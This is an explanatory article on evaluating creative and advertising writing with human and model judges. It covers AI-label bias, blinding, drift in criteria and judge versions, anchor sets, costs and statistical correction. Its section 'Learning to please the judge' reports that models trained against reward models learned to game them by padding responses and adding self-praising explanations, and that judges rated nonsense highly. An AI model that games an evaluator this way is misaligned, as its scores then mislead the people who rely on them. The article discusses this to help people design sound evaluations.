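Todasco and Cesare's result conflicts less with the others than it seems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in ratings between the human and AI labels, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −0.24 to 0.64. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports sixteen experiments on creative writing with some 27,000 participants. Calling a text AI-written lowered its ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In Todasco and Cesare's study, a drop of that size would have been about 0.29 points, well inside the interval. The study had about 85 readers for each label and would have needed around 370 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a drop.

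The penalty in the sixteen experiments was small but persistent. Even prize-winning human stories lost appeal when readers thought AI had written them, and describing the work as a collaboration between a person and an AI didn't reduce the penalty. These experiments compared an AI label with a human one and had no unlabelled group, so they can't show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them. The results are therefore compatible with the favouritism towards humans in the 2023 advertising experiment.

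### Why the size of the effect varies

Part of the variation comes from what readers were asked to do. Zhu and colleagues, and Haverals and Martin, had people choose between two labelled texts, while Todasco and Cesare's readers scored a single story. When two texts are about equally good, a small bias can decide the choice. Suppose an AI label lowers a text's score by 0.29 points, as above, and a reader's scores for two equally good texts vary independently by about 1.4 points. Readers would then choose the text labelled human about 56 per cent of the time, and swapping the labels would change how often a text is chosen by about 12 percentage points. That is close to the 13.7 points that Haverals and Martin found among people.

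Seeing both labels together may also affect how people rate the work. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports experiments in which people rated pairs of paintings. A human-labelled painting could seem more creative when the one beside it was labelled as AI-made than when both were labelled as human-made.

Neither explanation accounts for a change of 33 points. Hurried workers may be part of the cause, since Zhu and colleagues accepted people with approval rates as low as 80 per cent and answers that took only 20 seconds. A worker in a hurry can choose by the label without reading. If a third of the workers had always picked the text labelled human and the others had ignored the labels, the human Wikipedia texts would have won 66 per cent of the time with correct labels and 33 per cent with swapped ones. The actual figures were 65 and 32. This doesn't prove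 that the workers were careless, because a milder prejudice among all of them would give the same totals.

The judge's task also matters. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Of those who saw an author label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds. A reader can accept an argument without admiring its author, but the literary experiments asked for something closer to admiration. Raj and colleagues found that AI-labelled writing seemed less authentic, and that this could explain its lower ratings.

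The effect of an AI label can also depend on the reader's attitude to AI, which an average can hide. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but readers with a high opinion of AI showed no such gap. A panel of worried copywriters and a panel of AI enthusiasts could therefore react very differently to the same label. Some people also don't notice the label, and Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their 300 participants for failing to identify the stated author.

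### When the style gives the source away

A judge who sees no label may still guess the source and react to that guess. How often the guess is right depends on the judge and the text. In Zhu and colleagues' unlabelled comparisons, workers did no better than chance at identifying the source of the Wikipedia and persuasive texts. But in the experiment with stories written from three given words, both lay raters and trained students usually identified the source.

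Experience with chatbots seems to make people better at detecting AI text. In a pilot for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the only annotator with high accuracy edited AI text every day. The researchers then recruited more people with similar backgrounds in writing or editing, and found that they detected AI text reliably. Many copywriters now have this experience, so blinding may work worst on the practitioners whose opinions clients most want.

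If a blinded judge guesses the source correctly 80 per cent of the time and treats every guess as a label, roughly 60 per cent of a real label's effect would remain, because the wrong guesses cancel out an equal number of right ones (0.8 − 0.2). The true figure is probably lower, because people hold a guess less firmly than something they have been told. Judges may also doubt a real label. Some participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) rejected or reinterpreted the label they were given because the style didn't fit their idea of how people or AI systems write.

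Asking judges to guess the source reveals this problem, but the timing of the question affects the answer. Zhu and colleagues asked for the guess first, which made every worker think about authorship before choosing. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked only after people had chosen between a human and an AI advertisement. They report a penalty of 21.2 percentage points where people spotted the AI ad, and describe 29.4 per cent of participants as choosing the AI ad "despite knowing its origin". But these people chose before they were asked, so they may not have thought about its origin at the time. The preference may also have caused the guess, if people who liked an ad concluded that a person must have written it.

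The same uncertainty applies to the trained writers' dislike of text that a detector could identify as AI-written. Blinding failed if they recognised the prose as AI-written and marked it down for that, but not if they would have disliked its clichés whoever wrote them.

### Names revealed after each vote

Feedback can also undo blinding by letting judges learn which style belongs to which model. *Creativity Benchmark* named the models after every vote and gave participants a personal ranking of them after 15 votes. A participant who had just seen three DeepSeek ideas identified might recognise the fourth, and someone whose favourite product ranked near the bottom might start looking for reasons to like it.

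The damage was probably small for most people. On average, participants saw each model named only about twice, which gave them very little chance to learn its style. Heavy voters are a greater concern, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Bhat and colleagues could test this by comparing each participant's early votes with their later ones, or by refitting the ranking with only each participant's first 15 votes.

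The feedback also gave the volunteers a reason to continue, since it included a personal ranking. A safer design would keep the ranking but withhold all names until the end of a fixed batch, and exclude any later votes from the results.

### What writers did when they learned the source

Chakrabarty and Dhillon told their 28 writers about the AI's authorship only after all the judging was over. A few weeks later, 21 of the writers took part in hour-long interviews. Before the interview, each received 15 comparisons that the AI had won. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's excerpt to another writer's.

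Some writers questioned the standards they had used. The one who admitted looking mainly for readability worried about having "gone for the easier as opposed to the more unique". Another observed that smooth, polished prose tends to win when a reader sees a short piece without context. Others explained the result by pointing to the amount of text the model had learned from, or to how it produces polished prose instantly while they revise slowly.

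Several writers lost confidence in their judgement. One was "pretty horrified" to be worse than expected at telling AI writing apart, which suggests that the blinding had worked. Another, who often edits school essays and considered herself good at spotting AI, called the excerpts surprising and frightening. A teacher thought of running all her students' work through a detector. One writer who had picked the AI's writing was disappointed because "you want to always be picking the person".

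Some went further and changed their view of what writing is for. One described it as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which people miss out on when a machine writes the page for them. Others said its value lies in new insight or human experience.

These revisions affect blind tests differently. Writers who decide to reward originality over smoothness can still judge unlabelled text, but those who decide that human effort and intention are what count would need to know who wrote it. Neither position is unreasonable, but if a panel includes both kinds of writer, its members are judging different things.

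The interviews don't show how common such changes would be among judges who saw a fairer sample. The writers reviewed only comparisons that the AI had won, although the trained judges had preferred the human excerpt in most of the prompted pairs. The interviewer asked the writers directly whether the discovery had affected their confidence. None of them judged new excerpts afterwards, so it is unclear whether the standards they described would have changed their choices.

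### Model judges need blinding too

Authorship labels can sway model judges, even though models have no professional stake in the result. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the labels changed the models' choices two and a half times as much as people's. The effect remained when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they credited "an award-winning AI", so the wording didn't explain it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages that the same 14 models had written, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

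*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found something similar when models reviewed research papers. Marks did not change when a paper stated that AI had assisted its authors, but every model marked papers down for stating that AI had done all the work. Anyone using a model judge should therefore remove bylines, disclosure notes and revealing file names from the prompt.

A judge can still be biased when the writers' names are hidden. Tutone and colleagues' model judge rated AI stories above human ones without being told who had written either. Self-preference can also persist, since a model may favour familiar wording without identifying its source.

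Without labels, Haverals and Martin's 13 models chose the AI passage 49.4 per cent of the time, which shows that a preference for machine text isn't universal. But the average could hide opposite preferences among the models, and they were asked about matching a style, for which a story's general polish may matter less. Queneau's book may also have been in the models' training data, in which case they could have recognised the human passages even with his name hidden.

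The two biases would be especially misleading together, because a judge that tends to prefer machine prose but marks down anything labelled as AI could look fair if the biases cancelled out and produced an even split.

### When the audience will see a label

Blinding is the wrong choice if the client wants to know how customers will react to an ad that carries an AI label, because the label is then part of the ad. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a loss large enough to reverse a decision. In the Instagram campaign described earlier, a 31 per cent cut would lower the AI images' click rate from 0.98 to 0.68 per cent, barely above the designer's 0.65 per cent.

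The loss probably varies widely between products. An article from MediaCat UK describes an analysis of eight studies in which disclosing the use of AI lowered click rates by 2.23 percentage points. Many live ads have click rates of about 1 per cent, so a drop of that size must come largely from settings where people click much more often. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker for ads that stressed machine efficiency.

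The effect of an AI label may depend on the idea as much as on the product. In the invented dog-food example, Idea A promises that "real owners" will tell their stories, and an AI label could make a customer doubt that the owners exist. Idea B has talking shelter dogs, which are clearly fictional. Adams, in *AI Transparency Won't Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem*, argues that disclosure is useful when AI affects an ad's authenticity or the identity of the people in it, and that saying only that "AI was used" may not resolve the customer's doubt. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) notes that wording and presentation affect how people understand such labels, so a test should use the exact label that customers will see.

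A labelled test can't replace a blind one, because a poor result could come from the copy or the label. Running both tests, with different people in each, separates the two effects. If the copy does well without the label and badly with it, a rewrite may not help, and the client has to decide whether the saving from using AI is worth the weaker response.

### A short protocol

1. Decide what the judges must not know: whether a person or a model wrote each text, which model it was, or which prompt produced it. Keep the same information from anyone who presents the texts to them.
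2. Give every writer and model the same brief and length limit. Remove stray introductions and formatting, but don't correct the language on one side only.
3. Leave out well-known work, and never show judges anything they wrote or edited.
4. Shuffle the order for people. Show each pair to a model judge in both orders, without bylines or disclosure notes.
5. Collect every verdict, with a short reason, before revealing any names or results.
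6. After the last verdict, ask the judges to guess the source of each text, say how sure they are and explain what gave it away. "No idea" should be an allowed answer.
7. Ask a separate group with similar experience only to guess the sources. Their guesses can't be a by-product of having chosen a favourite.
8. Report how often the guesses were right, and compare the verdicts on texts that were easy to identify with those on texts that were not. If the preference appears only where the source was obvious, the judges may have been reacting to the source.
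9. If the public will see an AI label, test the labelled version on a fresh sample of the intended audience.

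## Drift in criteria, judges and raters

Even a well-blinded test shows only what its judges preferred at the time. Its results can become outdated as practitioners revise their standards, vendors replace their models, new copy stops resembling old copy, and writers learn what the judge scores highly. An agency that validates a model judge in January and relies on it until December assumes that none of these changes is important.

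### A gap is not a change

People also use "drift" for a difference that was there from the start. Bhat and colleagues warn that model judges can "drift from expert preferences", but they compared judges with practitioners only once, so their results can't show whether the two were moving apart. Surge AI, which runs a rival benchmark, found another standing difference, between expert writers and Claude 3.7, which scores EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard. They agreed as little as 43 per cent of the time.

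A constant error is easier to correct than one that drifts. If a judge always scores two points too low, the user can add two points. But if it starts scoring four points too low in June, adding two is no longer enough, and the user can't tell this from the scores.

### Standards that change with reading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine software developers use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. Users approve or reject sample outputs, and the tool looks for checks that match their verdicts. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other things mentioned in tweets.

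The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to do some grading to work out their criteria. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two developers at first rejected any output containing an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One developer twice rejected an output just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grades don't prove that a standard has stayed the same.

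The study was small and the task wasn't creative, but something similar happened with prose in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026). A participant scoring student essays added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays in which they seemed to matter.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes are real improvements or just reactions to the outputs people happened to see. Suppose a copywriter reads forty dog-food ideas and, after the tenth rescue story, starts rejecting them. She may have noticed a cliché that customers are tired of too, or this batch may have contained too many rescue stories. Trying her new rule on ideas from other writers and models would help show which explanation is right.

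Either way, she judged the first ideas more leniently than the last. Giving each judge a different order keeps this drift from favouring particular ideas, and showing her the first twenty again at the end would measure it. Ordinary inconsistency produces changes in both directions, so if she reverses six approvals and no rejections, her standard has probably become stricter. Six changes would all go the same way by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

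Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle in longer sessions, because their participants kept adapting their criteria to the outputs. They suggest that people may need to reconsider their criteria whenever the outputs change, such as after a switch to a new model.

### When the vendor replaces the judge

Model judges also change when vendors update them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same vendor all showed a shift in average score:

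| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer judges were not consistently harsher or more lenient than older ones. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen scores fall so sharply that its students' writing seemed to have become much worse. Yet the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so anyone who checked only the correlation would have missed the change. The provider also closed Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model never scored the English essays.

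A change that lowers every score equally does not affect pairwise comparisons, but a new judge may also rank the texts differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate these cases in a study of three open models that scored machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. They treat this as mainly a change of scale, which can be corrected. But 37 per cent of the proposals in Qwen 3.5's top 30 per cent were not in Qwen 3.6's. Some of that turnover is noise, since the same judge also varies between runs, but a client who develops only the best-scoring ideas would still have got a noticeably different set.

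No correction can fix the scores from Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. Its written assessments were specific to each proposal, so someone who read only those would not have noticed the problem. Of the proposals in its top 30 per cent, 59 per cent were missing from its predecessor's top 30 per cent, not far from the 70 per cent expected if both models had chosen at random. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the model could still tell good from bad when reviewing computer code.

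Upgrading a judge model may not make its judgements more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

Users can specify an exact model version where the vendor allows it, which prevents silent updates but not random variation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 changed about 5 per cent of its verdicts when it judged the same set of chat questions again, and Sonnet 4.6 changed about 4 per cent. The two versions also ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of systems in opposite orders. A fixed version can be used only while the vendor offers it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, and advises checking any score threshold against current human decisions for each version.

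These studies used essays, research proposals and chat, so the size of the shifts may differ for advertising. But an agency that compares this year's scores with last year's has the same problem if the judge has changed.

### New writing, old judge

A judge that hasn't changed can become less accurate because the writing it judges has changed. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, every judge did worse on the newer answers. This may partly be because the newer answers were harder to judge, but retraining on newer answers consistently helped, so the old training data was part of the cause. Judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones. Judges of creative work may become outdated sooner than judges of mathematics,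 because mathematical answers are right or wrong, while creative writing changes in style as well as quality.

The word "delve" shows how quickly a sign of AI writing can go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studied papers from a human-computer interaction conference and tracked seventeen words that researchers had linked to AI text. By 2024, eleven of them were more than twice as common as in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, seven of the eleven had fallen below their earlier level. A judge that learned in 2024 to mark down "delve" would now miss much AI writing and penalise some human writers who like the word.

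It is unclear whether writers or the models dropped these words. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline around the time researchers pointed them out, which suggests that writers started avoiding them. The CHI study argues that the models more likely changed, because writers avoiding known signs of AI should have dropped all of them, and some stayed common. *Beyond Via* (2026) supports this explanation, since it found that newer models had stopped using both words.

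Practitioners' reactions can also change with how a model writes. The trained writers tested by Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly rejected AI prose produced by prompting, but the same writers narrowly preferred AI prose from models fine-tuned on an author's books. A model judge that had learned from the first set of verdicts to mark down AI prose would have been wrong about the second.

Readers may also be growing tired of AI style. Showing this would require giving the same texts to similar readers in different years, but the available evidence is about writers. According to *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025), people's writing moved towards AI style in early 2023, then partly back from late 2023. The paper attributes the reversal to writers avoiding a style that had become stigmatised. If so, readers probably dislike that style more than they used to. However, changes in the models people use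 for editing could produce the same pattern.

### Learning to please the judge

Writing also changes in response to the judge. A developer can have a model write many drafts, let a judge score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring drafts more likely. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used a model judge this way and reports that 92 to 97 per cent of the trained model's output was rated excellent, depending on the measure.

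High scores after such training can mean better writing, better exploitation of the judge's weaknesses, or both. Suppose a judge's scores depend equally on quality and on irrelevant polish, and the two are unrelated. Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts then selects for polish as strongly as for quality, so only half of the improvement in score comes from better quality.

Reward models often favour long responses and responses that end by explaining or praising themselves. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that, in creative writing, a model trained against a conventional reward model, which gives each text a single score, learned to produce both. Its responses were 45 per cent longer than those of a model trained with a different kind of reward model, and contained about seven times as much redundant explanation. In advertising, this might be a dog-food slogan followed by a paragraph on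 how boldly it captures the bond between dogs and people. A ban on explanations, like the one in *Creativity Benchmark*, prevents this but not subtler ways of gaining a higher score.

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes tests by the researcher Christoph Heilig, who asked OpenAI's models to rate increasingly absurd versions of a plain passage about a man walking in the rain. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave high marks to near-nonsense such as "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". A writing model trained for long enough against such a judge could learn to exploit this preference and produce prose that no practitioner would accept.

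Light use of a judge may be much less risky than training a model on its scores. Zhang and Yang tested six rounds of revision against a judge and found no moderate or large effect specific to that judge. The risk is somewhere in between for copywriters who get a model's score on every draft, since over months they can learn what it tends to score highly. Practitioners who occasionally compare old and new work without seeing the scores can check whether the copy is improving as much as the scores are.

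### Amazon's attempt to keep up

Liu and colleagues designed a system called AutoEval-Update to keep Amazon's ad checker in line with changing products, policies and marketing priorities. It works as follows:

1. Select a sample of ads. The paper's example is 1,000 keywords, with their ads, from 20 million a day.
2. Have the checker score them with its current prompt.
3. Have people review the same ads.
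4. Give both sets of verdicts to a stronger "critic" model, which reports where they disagree and suggests causes, such as an ambiguous criterion.
5. Revise the prompt to deal with those causes.
6. Repeat until performance reaches a target or stops improving, then have an expert review the final prompt before it goes into use.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the sample: at random, by picking ads on which the checker was least certain, and by spreading the sample across product categories and levels of past performance. They tested the revised prompts on ads that had played no part in the revision:

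| Prompt | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.69% | 10.92% | 68.39% |
| Revised, random sample | 14.37% | 15.52% | 70.67% |
| Revised, uncertain ads | 17.82% | 10.34% | 72.69% |
| Revised, diverse sample | 13.22% | 22.41% | 66.89% |

(The errors in the last three rows imply accuracies of 70.11, 71.84 and 64.37 per cent, slightly different from the reported ones.)

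The paper reports that all three methods improved on the original prompt, but one of them, the diverse sample, lowered accuracy, though it also produced the fewest wrongly accepted ads. Even the best revision's improvement could easily be luck. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 174 ads, on which the original prompt would have made 55 mistakes and the best revision 49.

The critic model was bad at setting acceptance thresholds. Its thresholds gave an accuracy of 51.72 per cent (84 mistakes), compared with 70.67 per cent (52 mistakes) for one set chosen by experts. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that people still need to set the thresholds.

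The experiment used old human verdicts, so the standards didn't change while it ran. It tested whether the system could revise a prompt so that its judgments came closer to those verdicts. The harder task of following a changing standard remains untested. Each revision also changes the checker, so scores from before and after a revision are not directly comparable.

### Monitoring with an anchor set

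An anchor set is a fixed collection of items that practitioners have judged and that the judge scores again at intervals. It helps show whether the judge or the work has changed. If average scores for new ads fall, the ads may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. Because the anchors and their practitioner verdicts stay the same, any change in the judge's scores for them beyond random variation must come from the judge or its prompt.

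The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a judge agreed with practitioners on 75 per cent of pairs when the agency adopted it, and the agency wants to know if this falls to 65 per cent. If each round uses a new sample of pairs, the number needed per round is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. The result is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01, or about 325 pairs. With 50 pairs, agreement would have to fall by about 26 points to give the same chance of detection.

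Reusing the same pairs in each round usually reduces the number needed, because the mix of easy and hard pairs stays the same. That number then depends on how many verdicts change. If the judge goes from agreeing to disagreeing on 15 per cent of the pairs and from disagreeing to agreeing on 5 per cent, the formula becomes 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.10²) / 0.10², or about 150 pairs. If the judge's two sets of verdicts were unrelated, reusing pairs would not reduce the number.

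Scores reveal some changes with far fewer items than yes-or-no verdicts do, because each score carries more information. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts in severity, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. An agency whose judge gives scores should therefore track the average score as well as agreement. An agency with a pairwise judge can count how many verdicts on the anchors have changed since the last round, and compare this with how many change when the same version judges them twice.

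Frequent checks for drift create false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of retesting after every new result and got false alarms in 75 per cent of runs on chat data in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and a tester who starts with £1 has at most a one in ten chance of reaching £10, however long the betting lasts. Large winnings are therefore good evidence that the claim is false, and the tester can check the total after every bet without raising the risk of a false alarm. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five ordinary items, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini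 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twenty items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each task.

When a vendor announces a new version of the judge, the agency can run both versions on the anchors before the old one disappears. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls. If the new scores have bunched together, the agency shouldn't use the new judge. Otherwise, if the order has changed by more than it would between repeat runs of the same judge, the agency needs to score old work again. If only the average has moved, a correction is enough.

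The anchors should resemble the work the judge will score. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on anchors that included selected clean and flawed proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on the wider collection, where the difference could have been due to chance.

### Why anchors age

Practitioners' verdicts on the anchors can go out of date. Suppose the anchors include the invented idea about shelter dogs interviewing their adopters, which practitioners loved in 2025. If three brands have since run similar campaigns, they may now find it stale. A judge that still praises the idea will pass the anchor test, while one that has correctly changed its verdict will seem to have got worse. Li points out that an anchor test measures agreement with the old human standard, so the anchors need refreshing when that standard changes.

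The anchors may also stop representing current writing. A set full of 2024 prose can show that a judge still recognises that year's faults, but not whether the judge misses newer ones.

Anchors can also leak into a model's training data. After Heilig published an earlier version of his experiment, he noticed that GPT's output described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. The phrases may instead have entered the training data by accident. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found that recent Claude models could name the first authors of published papers from their titles. Famous campaigns therefore make poor anchors. Even private anchors become less useful if a team keeps revising its prompt until the judge does well on them.

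An agency can deal with much of this by replacing part of the set each round and having practitioners blindly re-judge some of the older items. Practitioners will change some verdicts even if their taste is stable, so the agency also needs to know how often they do so over a short period. If they repeat 85 per cent of their verdicts after two weeks but only 70 per cent after a year, their standards have probably changed, and the agency should no longer mark the judge down for disagreeing with the old verdicts.

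## What judgements cost and how to combine the three kinds of judge

A practitioner's verdict on two passages of prose can cost several hundred times as much as a model's. Few agencies can afford to have practitioners judge everything, but a model's verdicts alone may be wrong without anyone noticing. Combining the two can make a small budget for practitioners go further, though for creative work the saving is usually much smaller than you might expect from the difference in price.

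### The price of a comparison

Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality and $100 for ten comparisons of style, with a short written reason for each choice. They paid $75 for each new excerpt they commissioned. Three trained writers judged each of the 240 pairs on both questions, so the judgements cost about $12,600 at these rates.

Estimating from hourly rates gives a similar cost. For *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) paid 15 theatre and film professionals £100 an hour to write scripts with a language model and discuss the results. This wasn't blind judging, but the rate suggests what such professionals charge. If comparing two passages and explaining the choice takes five minutes, each comparison costs £8.33 at that rate.

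Crowd raters cost far less. Klinge and colleagues paid £8.12 an hour, and raters took about 22 minutes to judge five pairs of stories, which comes to about 60p a pair. Gienapp and colleagues paid $5.50 for 15 pairs of shorter factual texts, or 37 cents a pair. They report a cost of 6 cents per judgement because each worker answered seven questions about every pair, but someone who needs only one answer per pair still has to pay workers to read both texts. Pilots, platform fees and tax added nearly half again to the workers' pay.

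In the same study, 10,556 verdicts from GPT-4o cost $44.70, or just under one cent to judge a pair of passages in both orders. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and prices vary widely between models. If a model costs $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $25 per million of output, two 450-word passages with instructions take about 1,500 tokens, and one-line verdicts in both orders cost 1.6 cents. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the price rises to nearly 12 cents, most of it for the reasoning.

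| Judge and task | Stated price | Price per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality (Chakrabarty and Dhillon) | $75 for ten pairs | $7.50 |
| Trained writers, style (Chakrabarty and Dhillon) | $100 for ten pairs | $10 |
| Theatre and film professionals (Mirowski and colleagues) | £100 an hour | £8.33, at five minutes each |
| Crowd raters, stories (Klinge and colleagues) | £8.12 an hour | £0.60 |
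| Crowd raters, factual texts (Gienapp and colleagues) | $5.50 for 15 pairs | $0.37 |
| GPT-4o, factual texts (Gienapp and colleagues) | $44.70 for 10,556 verdicts | under $0.01, both orders |

### Recruitment, delay and wrong choices

Practitioners are also harder to find. Chakrabarty and Dhillon could hire only writers living in the United States, because their university's payment system required an American tax number. *Creativity Benchmark* relied on volunteers recruited through trade bodies. The volunteers gave 11,012 verdicts, which would have cost about $82,600 at $7.50 each.

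The time a review takes can matter as much as its price. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that using human experts to repeat its checks of judges' consistency would cost $81,981 and take 100 days. Liu and colleagues report that replacing human reviewers with their automatic checker for Amazon's search ads cut costs 200-fold and processing time 42-fold. At those rates, a review that would cost $10,000 and take six weeks would cost $50 and take a day.

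Choosing the wrong ad can cost more than all of these. Suppose the better of two ads would earn $20,000 more than the other. A judge who picks it 75 per cent of the time is worth $5,000 more than tossing a coin (0.25 × $20,000), and one who picks it 60 per cent of the time is worth $2,000 more. The marketers who picked the better-selling ad 52 per cent of the time would be worth only $400 more, so a client who cares about sales shouldn't pay much for their opinion on which ad will sell better.

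### How many judgements are enough?

When one competitor wins a share p of comparisons, the number needed to distinguish p from an even split is roughly:

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

Like the earlier calculation for anchor sets, this one allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The prices below are based on $7.50 for a practitioner, 37 cents for a crowd rater and one cent for a model.

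| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Practitioners | Crowd raters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 160 | $1,200 | $60 | $1.60 |
| 55% | 780 | $5,850 | $290 | $7.80 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $36,750 | $1,800 | $49 |

In *Creativity Benchmark*, the best model has a 61 per cent win rate against the worst. Detecting that difference reliably takes 160 practitioner verdicts, even though it is the widest in the study. Halving the win rate's distance from 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed.

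The formula holds only if the verdicts are independent. Ten verdicts on each of 16 briefs give less information than one verdict on each of 160, because some briefs suit one model. If verdicts on the same brief have a correlation of 0.2, the 160 verdicts on 16 briefs are equivalent to 160 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 57, independent ones. Adding briefs is therefore usually better than adding judges for each brief.

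### More verdicts won't remove a bias

The cheaper verdicts in the table may also reflect a different preference. In the author-style experiment, about 400 lay verdicts, costing roughly $150, would usually have been enough to detect lay readers' preference for prompted AI text, but collecting more of them would not have shown that trained writers preferred the human text.

Large samples can make a biased judge more misleading. Suppose practitioners would choose copywriting model A over model B 48 per cent of the time, but a language model judge chooses A 55 per cent of the time. After 100 verdicts, the judge's 95 per cent range is about 45 to 65 per cent, which includes the practitioners' figure. After 10,000 verdicts, the range is 54 to 56 per cent, and A looks like the certain winner even though practitioners slightly prefer B. Spotify makes the same point about A/B tests, where even an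 infinite number of model predictions would measure only the effect on the model, not on users.

High agreement with people doesn't remove this risk. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges and counted how often they produced a significant difference where none existed. On five-point ratings, false findings were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because random errors hide an erratic judge's bias, while even a small bias in a precise judge looks like a real difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but one judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false findings about 37 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

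### Correcting the model with a small sample

The remedy is to measure the judge's average error and subtract it. The model judges a large set of pairs. Practitioners and the model both judge a small random sample from the same pool, and the average difference between them corrects the model's result:

estimate = average model verdict on the large set + average of (practitioner − model) on the sample

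A verdict counts as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If the model alone judges N pairs, and practitioners and the model both judge another n, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = Var(model) / N + Var(practitioner − model) / n

Buying more model verdicts shrinks only the first term, because the second depends on the number of practitioner verdicts and how much the model's errors vary.

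Suppose a model judge compares 5,000 pairs of ads by models A and B and chooses A's ad in 60 per cent of them. Practitioners and the judge also compare another 200 random pairs:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner picks A | 86 | 18 | 104 |
| Practitioner picks B | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

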